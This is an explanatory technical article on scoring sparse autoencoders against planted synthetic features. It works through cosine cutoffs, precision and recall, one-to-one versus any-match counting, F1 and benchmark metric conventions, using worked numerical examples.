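# Precision, Recall and Cosine Cutoffs for Scoring Whether a Sparse Dictionary Has Recovered Planted Features

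## Planting known features and checking whether a dictionary finds them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network to try to break that activity into parts a person can understand. They often test the method on artificial data first. They choose a set of directions, build the data from them, train the autoencoder on the data alone, and report the share of the chosen directions that it learned. This share, called the "feature recovery rate" or "atom detection rate", among other names, always depends on how close a learned direction must be to a chosen one to count as a match.

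### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a language model turns a piece of text into an activation vector, a list of *d* numbers that one can picture as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space. Each number is called a "neuron", and many neurons don't correspond to a single recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

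A common explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, and under this hypothesis each feature has its own direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. At most *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in *d* dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines interference as a reading along one feature's direction also picking up any active feature that overlaps with it.

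Sparsity limits this interference, because two overlapping features are seldom active together if each is absent from most inputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions. Superposition therefore occurs in toy networks under a fairly natural set-up, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to large models.

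### What a sparse autoencoder does

If activation vectors really are sparse sums of directions, one can try to work backwards from the sums to the directions. Signal-processing researchers call this problem dictionary learning: the full set of directions is the dictionary, and each direction in it is an atom. A sparse autoencoder attacks the problem with two layers of weights and *M* internal units, the latents, usually many more than *d*. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires on an activation vector *x*. The decoder then adds up the latents' own directions in those amounts:

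$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j w_j .$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of latent *j*, $w_j$ is its decoder direction, the two *b*'s are constant offsets, and σ is a function that, in the simplest case, sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to *x* while most of the $z_j$ are zero. Bricken and colleagues encourage zeros by adding a penalty on the sum of the latent activations (an L1 penalty) to the squared reconstruction error. TopK instead keeps the *k* largest activations on each sample and sets the rest to zero. Training needs some pressure toward sparsity because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways, and reconstruction error alone does not favor the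 original directions.

This objective does not include the true features. The hope is that the sparse description that minimizes the objective is also the one that generated the data.

### Why real models offer no answer key

Nobody can directly check whether a dictionary has recovered a real network's features, because nobody has a list of them. Bricken and colleagues looked for a number that would show whether their autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory. Researchers have since relied on indirect evidence, such as how well a description in words predicts when a latent fires.

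Indirect evidence can mislead badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some of their parts frozen at random values or held close to them. These scored 0.87 on an interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. If random directions can do nearly as well, a good score is weak evidence that the directions are right. This is why artificial data is appealing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that one can compute an autoencoder's ground-truth quality only on such data.

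### Building the artificial data

The recipe varies in its details, but the core is short:

1. Draw *m* random directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ in *d* dimensions, with *m* larger than *d*, and scale each to length one. These are the planted features.
2. For each sample, switch on a few of the features at random.
3. Give each active feature a random strength $a_i$, and leave the others at zero.
4. Add them up: $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$.
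5. Train a dictionary of *M* latents on a large supply of these sums, and on nothing else.

The experimenter withholds the planted features' directions and strengths from the dictionary, and uses the directions only to score the result. In the simpler of their two versions, Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each with a 0.625% chance of being active, so about 20 were active in a typical sample.

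Real features are unlikely to be this tidy, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes the planted ones more realistic. Some occur far more often than others, and some tend to occur together. Many sit in a hierarchy in which a child ("golden retriever") can be active only when its parent ("dog") is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that the data obey the superposition picture by construction, so passing the test is only a minimum requirement, and an autoencoder that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model.

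### Comparing two directions

Marking the result takes a measure of closeness between a planted feature *v* and a latent's decoder direction *w*. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, take the planted feature *v* = (1, 0) and a latent with direction *w* = (4, 3). Their dot product is 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4, and their lengths are 1 and 5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. A second planted feature at (0, 1) has cosine 0.6 with the same latent. Doubling the latent to (8, 6) changes neither cosine.

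Cosine similarity is used deliberately to ignore length, because the length of a decoder direction is partly arbitrary. A latent contributes the product $z_j w_j$ to the reconstruction, and doubling the direction while halving the activation leaves that product unchanged. Many methods fix the length at one to remove this ambiguity. Whether to ignore sign as well is less clear. Some papers take the absolute value of the cosine, so that a latent pointing exactly backwards also counts. That makes sense mainly when the strengths $a_i$ can be negative.

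The order of the latents is also arbitrary. Swapping latents 17 and 305, along with their encoder weights, doesn't change the autoencoder's output, so there is no reason to expect latent 17 to match planted feature 17. The experimenter has to compare every feature with every latent to find the best match. A planted feature's best cosine is the highest cosine it has with any latent, and a latent's best cosine is the highest it has with any planted feature.

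These numbers are more demanding than two-dimensional pictures suggest. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have cosines around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so they are nearly perpendicular when $d$ is large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that even with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a planted feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour averages only about 0.15. A latent in that space is therefore very unlikely to reach 0.8 with a planted feature by chance.

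### Recovery as a detection problem

Suppose the experimenter fixes a cutoff τ and declares a match whenever the cosine between a planted feature and a latent is at least τ. Scoring the dictionary then looks like any other detection problem, with the planted features as the targets and the latents as the detections. The experimenter can count how many targets the dictionary found and how many of its detections correspond to a target.

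Recall at τ answers the first. It is the share of planted features that have a match:

$$\text{Recall}(\tau) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\Big\{\, i : \max_{j} \cos(v_i, w_j) \ge \tau \Big\}.$$

Precision at τ answers the second. It is the share of latents that match at least one planted feature:

$$\text{Precision}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\,\#\Big\{\, j : \max_{i} \cos(v_i, w_j) \ge \tau \Big\}.$$

The symbol # means "the number of". Both formulas count a feature or latent if it has at least one match, which is one of several possible counting rules.

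Suppose the planted features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has three latents: (4, 3), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). At a cosine cutoff of 0.75, the first latent matches the first feature and the second latent matches the second. The third latent matches neither, because its highest cosine similarity with a feature is 0.71. Recall is therefore 2 out of 2 and precision is 2 out of 3. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 for the same dictionary removes the first latent's match, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8, so recall falls to 1 out of 2 and precision to 1 out of 3.

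Precision and recall are of little use separately. A dictionary with an enormous number of latents can find every planted feature even if most of its latents match none, and a dictionary with a single correct latent has perfect precision however many features it misses. Papers report recall far more often than precision. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) defines a Feature Recovery Rate, which is recall at τ except for an absolute value around the cosine. The paper also defines each latent's best cosine, which is enough to compute precision.

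Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use "precision" and "recall", but to score whether a latent fires at the right times. They pair each latent with its closest planted feature, and their precision is the share of the latent's firings on which that feature was active. A latent can point in nearly the right direction and still fire at the wrong times, so precision can be high for directions and low for firings. From here on, "precision" and "recall" refer to directions.

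A result from Korznikov and colleagues shows why it is worth counting recovered features as well as measuring reconstruction. They gave each autoencoder favorable settings, with 3,200 latents for 3,200 planted features and the right number of latents active per sample. BatchTopK, a widely used design that limits the total number of active latents across a batch, explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which many people would consider reasonable. But only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent, a recall of about 0.1%. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the features on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit on each sample, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

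### From counted atoms to averaged cosines

The method is older than sparse autoencoders. In *K-SVD*, a 2006 paper on the dictionary-learning algorithm of that name, Aharon et al. made 1,500 signals, each a mix of three random atoms. For each planted atom, they found the closest learned atom and counted a success if the distance was under 0.01, which amounts to a cosine above 0.99. Their test followed earlier ones of this kind. Later papers kept the procedure but used different names for the percentage of successes. *Dictionary learning under global sparsity constraint* (2012) calls it the "dictionary recovery rate", and *$\ell_1$-K-SVD* (Mukherjee, Basu and Seelamantula, 2014) calls it the "atom detection rate". *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) reports the share of atoms recovered at a strict cutoff and at a looser one, and treats atoms that pass only the looser one as potentially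 recoverable with more training.

Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at Conjecture, brought the planted-feature test to sparse autoencoders in their 2022 report *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They weren't sure beforehand that the method would work, because an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoder recovered the planted features almost completely, even when the dictionary had several times more latents than there were planted features. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the result and lists two further replications, but notes that the original method struggled on real models.

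The planted problem in that report was a fairly gentle one by current standards:

| Test | Planted features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Active per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon et al. | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 2 | 5 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 34 |

Sharkey and colleagues also scored their dictionaries differently. They used no cutoff. They took each planted feature's best cosine and averaged over all the features, a score they called mean max cosine similarity:

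$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(v_i, w_j).$$

This wasn't entirely new, since Mukherjee and colleagues had reported an average of one minus the best absolute cosine beside their detection rate. Like recall, this average is taken over the planted features, so surplus latents that match nothing do not lower it. Averages remain common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with features one to one and average the cosines, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does much the same.

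Two dictionaries can have the same average cosine similarity even if one recovers many more planted features than the other. Suppose one dictionary finds half the planted features perfectly and reaches only 0.4 on the rest, while another reaches 0.7 on every feature. Both average 0.7. A cutoff of 0.9 separates them because it counts the features recovered, which is half of them for the first dictionary and none for the second. But a cutoff discards how close each feature came, so 0.89 scores the same as 0.4, and the result depends on a number the experimenter picked.

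## Counting recall and precision from the table of cosines

Two people can apply the same cutoff to the same dictionary and get different recall and precision, because one of them may ignore the sign of the cosines, leave out latents that never fire, or credit each feature only once. None of these choices is wrong in itself, but they can change the result a lot, as a small made-up dictionary shows.

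### A dictionary of six latents

Suppose an experimenter plants four features, f1 to f4, at right angles to one another in a ten-dimensional space, and trains a dictionary of six latents, L1 to L6. These are the cosines:

| | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | Best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| L2 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| L3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| L4 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
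| L5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| L6 (dead) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Best cosine | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.86 | |

L1 and L2 both point close to f1. L4 lies almost exactly halfway between f3 and f4. L6 is dead, meaning it didn't fire on any evaluation sample. The zeros keep the arithmetic simple. In a realistic test, with more features than dimensions, nearly every entry would be small but nonzero.

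A real table has the same layout, with a row for each of the *M* latents and a column for each of the *m* planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing 4,096 latents against their 16,384 features, which gives about 67 million cosines, but one matrix multiplication computes them all.

### From the table to the rates

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
inputs: V        planted features, one per row (m rows)
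        W        decoder directions, one per row
        fires    how often each latent fired on the evaluation samples
        tau      the cutoff

divide every row of V and W by its length
if dropping dead latents: keep only the rows of W with fires > 0
M = number of rows in W
C = W times V-transposed            # M by m table of cosines
if ignoring sign: C = |C|
hit = (C >= tau)                    # M by m table of yes/no

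features_found  = number of columns of hit with at least one yes
latents_matched = number of rows of hit with at least one yes
pairs           = size of the largest one-to-one matching in hit

any-match:   recall = features_found / m    precision = latents_matched / M
one-to-one:  recall = pairs / m             precision = pairs / M
```

Normalising the vectors first makes their dot product equal to their cosine. A decoder direction of length zero can't be normalised, because that would mean dividing by zero, so its latent should get a cosine of 0 with every feature.

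Whether to use signed or absolute cosines depends on which signs the feature strengths and learned coefficients can take. A latent in a standard sparse autoencoder can only fire positively. If the planted features also have only positive strengths, a latent that points backwards along a feature cannot stand in for it, because it subtracts the feature whenever it fires. Signed cosines are then the natural choice. Korznikov and colleagues use them, as does Plascencia (2026) in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. Absolute values suit the older signal-processing tests better. Mukherjee and colleagues drew their strengths from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half were negative. If the learned coefficients can also take either sign, flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

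Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take absolute values although their strengths are never negative. Chen and colleagues do too, even though they argue that the reverse of a feature often means something quite different or even contradictory. Suppose the six-latent example had a seventh latent with a cosine of −0.95 with f3. At a cutoff of 0.9, recall would be 2 out of 4 with signed cosines, because f3 would be unmatched, and 3 out of 4 with absolute values.

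*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes a real case of this. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions, then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. The network represented 22 of the features well, and in the best autoencoder, each of those 22 had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with some latent. But for two of them, the matched latent did not fire on any of 500 samples that contained the feature. In both cases, the network had stored two features as almost exact opposites, and a single latent was the best match for both. That latent always fired for the feature it pointed towards and never for the other. A signed count would have credited each of these latents with only one feature. Bal kept the absolute value for matching but recorded the sign next to it, so no information was lost.

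Opposite pairs like these are unlikely among random directions in a high-dimensional space. The choice of sign therefore probably matters little on data like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, where planted features are nearly perpendicular. It matters more when the features' directions come from training a network.

Whether to count dead latents is a harder choice. A dead latent contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so dropping dead latents gives the precision of the part of the dictionary that the autoencoder uses. Keeping them lowers precision when training has wasted capacity, which is useful for comparing training methods. The case for dropping them is stronger for recall. A dead latent might happen to point at a planted feature, and counting that feature as found would be generous, since the autoencoder never detects it.

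Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how many samples are checked. Plascencia calls a latent live if its activation exceeds a tiny threshold on at least one of 65,536 fresh samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many of the latents that looked dead in their BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders did fire, but less than once per detection window. A longer evaluation will therefore find more live latents and can change the precision of the same dictionary, so anyone who excludes dead latents should report the number of samples.

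The last step before counting is to apply the cutoff. Matches very close to it can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the method. On a deliberately poor autoencoder, Bal's code counted 18 of the 22 features as recovered on Linux and 19 on Windows, with the same library version, because of rounding in the last digit. One feature out of 22 is almost five percentage points, so small tests are especially sensitive to rounding. Plascencia trains in single precision but computes the outcomes in double precision, a precaution that takes little extra compute.

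### Any-match and one-to-one counting

The cutoff turns each cosine in the table into a yes or a no, and there are two common ways to count the results. Any-match counting credits a feature if its column contains at least one yes, and a latent if its row does. The formulas for recall and precision at τ use any-match counting. One-to-one counting pairs latents with features, using each at most once, and counts the pairs. Plascencia finds the largest possible number of pairs with an exact maximum bipartite matching algorithm.

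At a cutoff of 0.9, the example has three matches: L1 with f1, L2 with f1, and L3 with f2. Two of the four features have a match, so recall is 2/4. Three of the six latents have a match, so any-match precision is 3/6. One-to-one precision is only 2/6, because L1 and L2 can't both be paired with f1. Lowering the cutoff to 0.85 adds the match between L5 and f4. Lowering it to 0.7 adds both of L4's matches, and the best one-to-one pairing then puts L4 with f3 and L5 with f4.

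| Cutoff | Recall, either rule | Any-match precision | One-to-one precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2/4 | 3/6 (3/5) | 2/6 (2/5) |
| 0.85 | 3/4 | 4/6 (4/5) | 3/6 (3/5) |
| 0.7 | 4/4 | 5/6 (5/5) | 4/6 (4/5) |

The figures in parentheses leave out the dead latent, L6.

Both rules give the same recall here, but they can differ. Without L5, L4 would be the only match for both f3 and f4 at a cutoff of 0.7. Any-match recall would still be 4/4, while one-to-one recall would drop to 3/4. At the two higher cutoffs, no latent can match two features, because the squares of its cosines with perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so it can't have a cosine above about 0.707 with two of them. The two rules agree on recall at any cutoff where no latent matches more than one feature.

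Any-match and one-to-one counting can still give different precision because of latents like L2. L2 points close to a real feature, so it is correct under any-match counting, but it is surplus under one-to-one counting because L1 is already matched to f1. Any-match precision is better for someone who plans to inspect latents one at a time, since it measures how likely each is to point at something real, while one-to-one precision measures how much of the dictionary went into distinct features.

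The any-match table is also useful for diagnosis. Bal deliberately let several features match the same latent, because a one-to-one assignment would have hidden the latents that served two opposite features. A one-to-one count would have shown that something was missing, but only as a lower number. Both counts come from the same table, so it is simplest to compute both.

### F1 and the confusion matrix

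People often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into a single number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

In an ordinary detection problem, precision and recall both come from one table of outcomes, the confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is a detection that corresponds to a target, a false positive (FP) is a detection that doesn't, and a false negative (FN) is a target that no detection found. Precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN). Because TP is the same in both, the F1 score can be written as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

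Any-match counting breaks this, because the numerator of recall counts features and the numerator of precision counts latents. At a cutoff of 0.9, the example has two found and two missed features, which would make TP equal to 2, but it also has three matched and three unmatched latents, which would make TP equal to 3. No single confusion matrix fits four targets, six detections and both of these rates. The harmonic mean of 2/4 and 3/6 is 0.5, but the formula with counts gives 0.44 with TP = 2 and 0.55 with TP = 3. Anyone who reports an any-match F1 therefore needs to say how they computed it. The harmonic mean is a usable summary, but it can't be interpreted in the usual way, in terms of hits and misses.

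One-to-one counting restores the confusion matrix. Each pair is a true positive, each latent without a partner is a false positive, and each feature without a partner is a false negative. At 0.9 the example has 2 true positives, 4 false positives and 2 false negatives. Writing *T* for the number of pairs, this gives

$$R = \frac{T}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{T}{M}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2T}{m + M},$$

and an F1 of 4/10 = 0.4. At 0.85 it is 0.6, and at 0.7 it is 0.8. The any-match figures, computed as harmonic means, are higher at every cutoff: 0.5, 0.71 and 0.91.

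### Limits set by the size of the dictionary

Under one-to-one matching, recall and precision have the same numerator, so they are equal when the dictionary has as many latents as there are planted features. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 of each and reported only recall. One-to-one precision would have added nothing to one-to-one recall, but any-match precision would have added information because several latents could have matched the same feature.

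When the sizes differ, at least one of the rates cannot reach 1. The number of pairs *T* can exceed neither *m* nor *M*, and dividing by each in turn gives

$$R \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{m}\right), \qquad P \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{m}{M}\right).$$

A dictionary that is too narrow has a ceiling of *M*/*m* on recall, and one that is too wide has a ceiling of *m*/*M* on precision. These ceilings can be severe in published set-ups:

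| Set-up | Planted features | Latents | Highest recall | Highest precision | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-latent example | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Plascencia, narrowest dictionary | 256 | 128 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Bal | 22 | 128 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

In the example, the dictionary's one-to-one precision at a cutoff of 0.7 is already 4/6, the highest that any dictionary of six latents can reach against four features.

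*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a perfect oracle as a control. This artificial autoencoder has 4,096 decoder directions that exactly match the first 4,096 of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's planted features, and its latents fire exactly when they should. Its one-to-one precision is 1, but its recall over all 16,384 features is only 0.25. A trained dictionary of that width with a recall of 0.2 would therefore be doing rather well, though a reader would need *m* and *M* to know that.

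Any-match rates can exceed these ceilings. Recall can do so when one latent matches several features, as L4 does at a cutoff of 0.7. Width does not limit any-match precision, since a dictionary of a thousand copies of L1 would have a precision of 1.

### Raising one rate alone

Adding latents is an easy way to raise recall. Each new latent adds a row to the table without changing the others, so no feature can lose its match, and some may gain one. An experimenter could train ten dictionaries from different starting points, pool all their latents, and report a recall at least as high as the best of the ten. Only the one-to-one precision would get worse.

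Any-match precision might not reveal duplicates either. At a cutoff of 0.9, adding four near-copies of L1 to the example leaves recall at 2/4 but raises any-match precision from 3/6 to 7/10, although the dictionary has learned nothing new. One-to-one precision falls from 2/6 to 2/10.

Training a wider dictionary from scratch can lower recall as well as raise it, because all of its latents may end up somewhere else. Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and compared dictionaries of 256 and 512 latents at otherwise identical settings. With a strict cutoff of 0.95 and one-to-one counting, average recall rose from 0.001 to 0.036, or from less than one feature to about nine. Multiplying recall by 256 and dividing by the number of latents gives the one-to-one precision, which rose from 0.001 to about 0.018. The wider dictionary was therefore better, though still very poor. Precision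 would have halved if the extra latents had recovered no more features. None of the 200 autoencoders in Plascencia's main experiment recovered all the features.

Precision is just as easy to raise, by removing latents. Deleting L4, L5 and L6 from the example raises any-match precision at 0.9 to 3/3 without changing recall. Choosing which latents to delete by looking at the planted features would be cheating, but a filter that doesn't use them can have much the same effect. Chen and colleagues report that their method recovered nearly all of the 4,096 features, and that the neurons which didn't correspond to a feature stayed largely inactive. One-to-one precision can't exceed 0.25 over all 16,384 neurons, but it would probably be far higher over the frequently active ones alone. Both figures are legitimate measures of different sets of neurons.

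F1 offers some protection, since a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, but different dictionaries can have the same F1. At a cutoff of 0.9, the full six-latent dictionary finds two features and has four surplus latents, while a dictionary with only L1 finds one feature and has no surplus latents. Both have a one-to-one F1 of 0.4, so anyone choosing between them would want to see precision and recall separately.

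### Other scores with similar names

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports "coverage", the share of planted features matched above a cosine of 0.8, which is recall. Bal's "recovery precision" is also recall, because it is a share of the 22 well-represented features. For the best autoencoder it was 1.00, while one-to-one precision over the 128 latents could have been at most 0.17.

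The clash most likely to cause trouble is with SynthSAEBench, since many people use that benchmark. Its "precision", "recall" and "F1" concern firing, not direction. With *i*\*(*j*) for the planted feature closest to latent *j* by absolute cosine, however low that cosine is, the first two are:

$$\text{firing precision}_j = \frac{\#\{\text{samples with latent } j \text{ firing and } i^*(j) \text{ active}\}}{\#\{\text{samples with latent } j \text{ firing}\}},$$

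$$\text{firing recall}_j = \frac{\#\{\text{samples with latent } j \text{ firing and } i^*(j) \text{ active}\}}{\#\{\text{samples with } i^*(j) \text{ active}\}}.$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average each score over all the latents. In the six-latent example, suppose f2 is active on 100 samples, and L3 fires on 80, 60 of which contain f2. L3 has a firing precision of 0.75 and firing recall of 0.6. Its direction still counts as a match at a cutoff of 0.9, because the table of cosines contains no information about firing.

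When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let more latents fire on each sample in the benchmark, firing recall rose and firing precision fell. This trade-off does not depend on a cosine cutoff. The best firing F1 was about 0.88, from Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.97. None of these figures measures the share of planted features found. The perfect oracle has a firing F1 of 1 even though it contains only a quarter of the features, because the score is averaged over latents and so leaves out the missing features.

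The opposite can also happen. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes another control that shuffles a trained autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents. Each latent then fires for one feature and writes the direction for another, so the autoencoder is useless. But the shuffle only reorders the rows of the table of cosines, so recall and precision for directions would not change if every latent were kept in the count.

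In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compute recall and precision from sets of active latents, without using cosines. They present two planted features separately, note which latents fire for each, and then present both together. Recall is the share of the expected latents that still fire, and precision is the share of the firing latents that were expected.

SynthSAEBench has two scores based on direction. One, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is a one-to-one average of cosines. It uses the pairs with the highest total absolute cosine and divides that total by the smaller of *m* and *M*. In the example, the pairs have cosines of 0.97, 0.91, 0.71 and 0.86, and their total divided by 4 gives 0.86. Dividing by the smaller number removes the ceilings, so the perfect oracle scores 1, but surplus latents such as L2 and L6 do not lower the score.

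The other score, uniqueness, is closer to one-to-one precision. It is the number of different planted features that are the closest feature to some latent, divided by the number of latents:

$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{\#\{\, i^*(j) : j = 1, \dots, M \,\}}{M}.$$

In the example, the closest features are f1, f1, f2, f3, f4 and f3. Four of them are different, so uniqueness is 4/6. Uniqueness has no cutoff, so f3 would still count if L4 were missing, because it is the closest feature to L6, at a cosine of 0.20. High uniqueness therefore rules out heavy duplication but little else. With 4,096 random directions and 16,384 planted features, each about equally likely to be the closest, uniqueness would be about 0.88. If one counted only latents whose best cosine reached the cutoff, the score would equal one-to-one precision whenever no latent matched more than one feature. At a cutoff of 0.9, L1,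 L2 and L3 would contribute f1 and f2, for a score of 2/6.

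## What a latent can contain and still pass the cutoff

In the six-latent example, L1 and L3 both count as matches at a cutoff of 0.9, although L1 has a cosine of 0.97 with its feature and L3 only 0.91. Neither recall nor precision depends on what makes up the rest of a latent's direction. A latent with a cosine of 0.91 with one feature can also have a cosine of up to about 0.41 with a second, orthogonal feature, because the squares of the two cosines can add up to 1. That is much more than the 0.09 left after subtracting 0.91 from 1.

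### What fits inside the angle

A latent's direction, scaled to length one, is the sum of a part along the planted feature *v* and a part at right angles to it. If the cosine between the latent and *v* is *c*, the first part has length *c*, and by Pythagoras the second has squared length 1 − *c*². At a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the squared length lies outside the feature's direction.

Suppose that all of this 19% comes from one other feature *u*, at right angles to *v*. Call *u* the contaminant and let *b* be its weight relative to *v*, so that the latent points along *v* + *bu*. That vector has length $\sqrt{1 + b^2}$ and its dot product with *v* is 1, which gives

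$$\cos(v,\, v + bu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b^2}}.$$

The latent passes if this is at least τ. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the largest weight that the contaminant can have:

$$b \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{\tau^2} - 1}.$$

| Cutoff | Angle | Squared length outside the feature | Largest weight of one contaminant | Largest weight of each of ten equal contaminants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 51% | 1.02 | 0.32 |
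| 0.8 | 36.9° | 36% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 19% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 2% | 0.14 | 0.05 |

At a cutoff of 0.9, a latent can contain nearly half as much of a second feature as of the one it gets credit for. At 0.7, even an equal mixture of two features passes. Near the top of its range, the cosine changes little with contamination because it depends on the square of *b*, the amount of the second feature relative to the first. Cutting *b* from 0.48 to 0.14 only raises the cosine from 0.90 to 0.99. Squaring also removes the sign, so a latent with *b* = −0.48 scores the same as one with *b* = +0.48.

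The formula assumes that the features are perpendicular, but they can't all be when a test has more features than dimensions. The error is usually small. If a contaminant has a cosine of 0.15 with the feature, the limit at a cutoff of 0.9 rises from 0.48 to 0.53. That cosine is about the average between a feature and its nearest neighbour in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench.

### One large contaminant or many small ones

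With several perpendicular contaminants, the squares of their weights add up:

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \dots + b_n^2}}.$$

If a latent contains ten contaminants at a weight of 0.15 each, the squared weights sum to 0.225, so the cosine is 1/√1.225, or about 0.90. A single contaminant at 0.47 gives the same cosine. The cutoff does not distinguish these two latents, even though the contaminant weights add up to 1.5 in the first and 0.47 in the second.

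For someone trying to interpret a model, one large contaminant is probably worse than ten small ones. Suppose the encoder reads along the same direction that the decoder writes, every active feature has a strength of about 1, and responses are scaled so that the latent's response to its own feature is 1. The latent then responds at 0.47 to the large contaminant alone and at 1.47 when both features are present. People often name a latent by looking at the samples on which it fires most strongly. If the two features sometimes occur together, nearly all of those samples would contain both, and the name could easily end up describing the combination. Each small contaminant shifts the response by only 0.15, which ordinary variation in a feature's strength could hide, and at least four of the ten would have to be active together to have a larger effect than the large one.

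It is less clear which latent is better for editing. Adding the first latent's direction to a model's activations also adds a second concept at almost half the strength of the intended one, while adding the other latent's direction also adds traces of ten others. Those traces might have no effect on the network, or they might add up to something odd. A single unintended concept is at least easier to identify and subtract.

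The remainder may also belong to no feature, as with L3, whose cosines with the other three planted features are zero. If the data never vary along that leftover direction, it doesn't affect readings, but an edit would still push the activations somewhere they never normally go.

In a planted test, the table of cosines can show the difference between these cases. The second-highest cosine is 0.43 for the latent with one large contaminant and 0.14 for the latent with ten small ones. If the planted features already overlap by 0.15, the small contaminants are hard to detect individually.

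### How training produces mixed latents

Ordinary training produces such mixtures even on very easy data. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The most common feature was active on 34.5% of samples and the rarest on 5%, and an average sample contained 11 features. Random correlations made some pairs of features occur together more often than chance and others less often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents on 15 million samples, varying L0, the average number of latents that fire per sample.

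With L0 set to the true value of 11, the autoencoder learned the planted features exactly. With L0 at 5, every latent contained pieces of other features, and the latents for the most common features were affected most. With L0 at 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. The correct L0 is not enough on harder data, though, since BatchTopK failed almost completely in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

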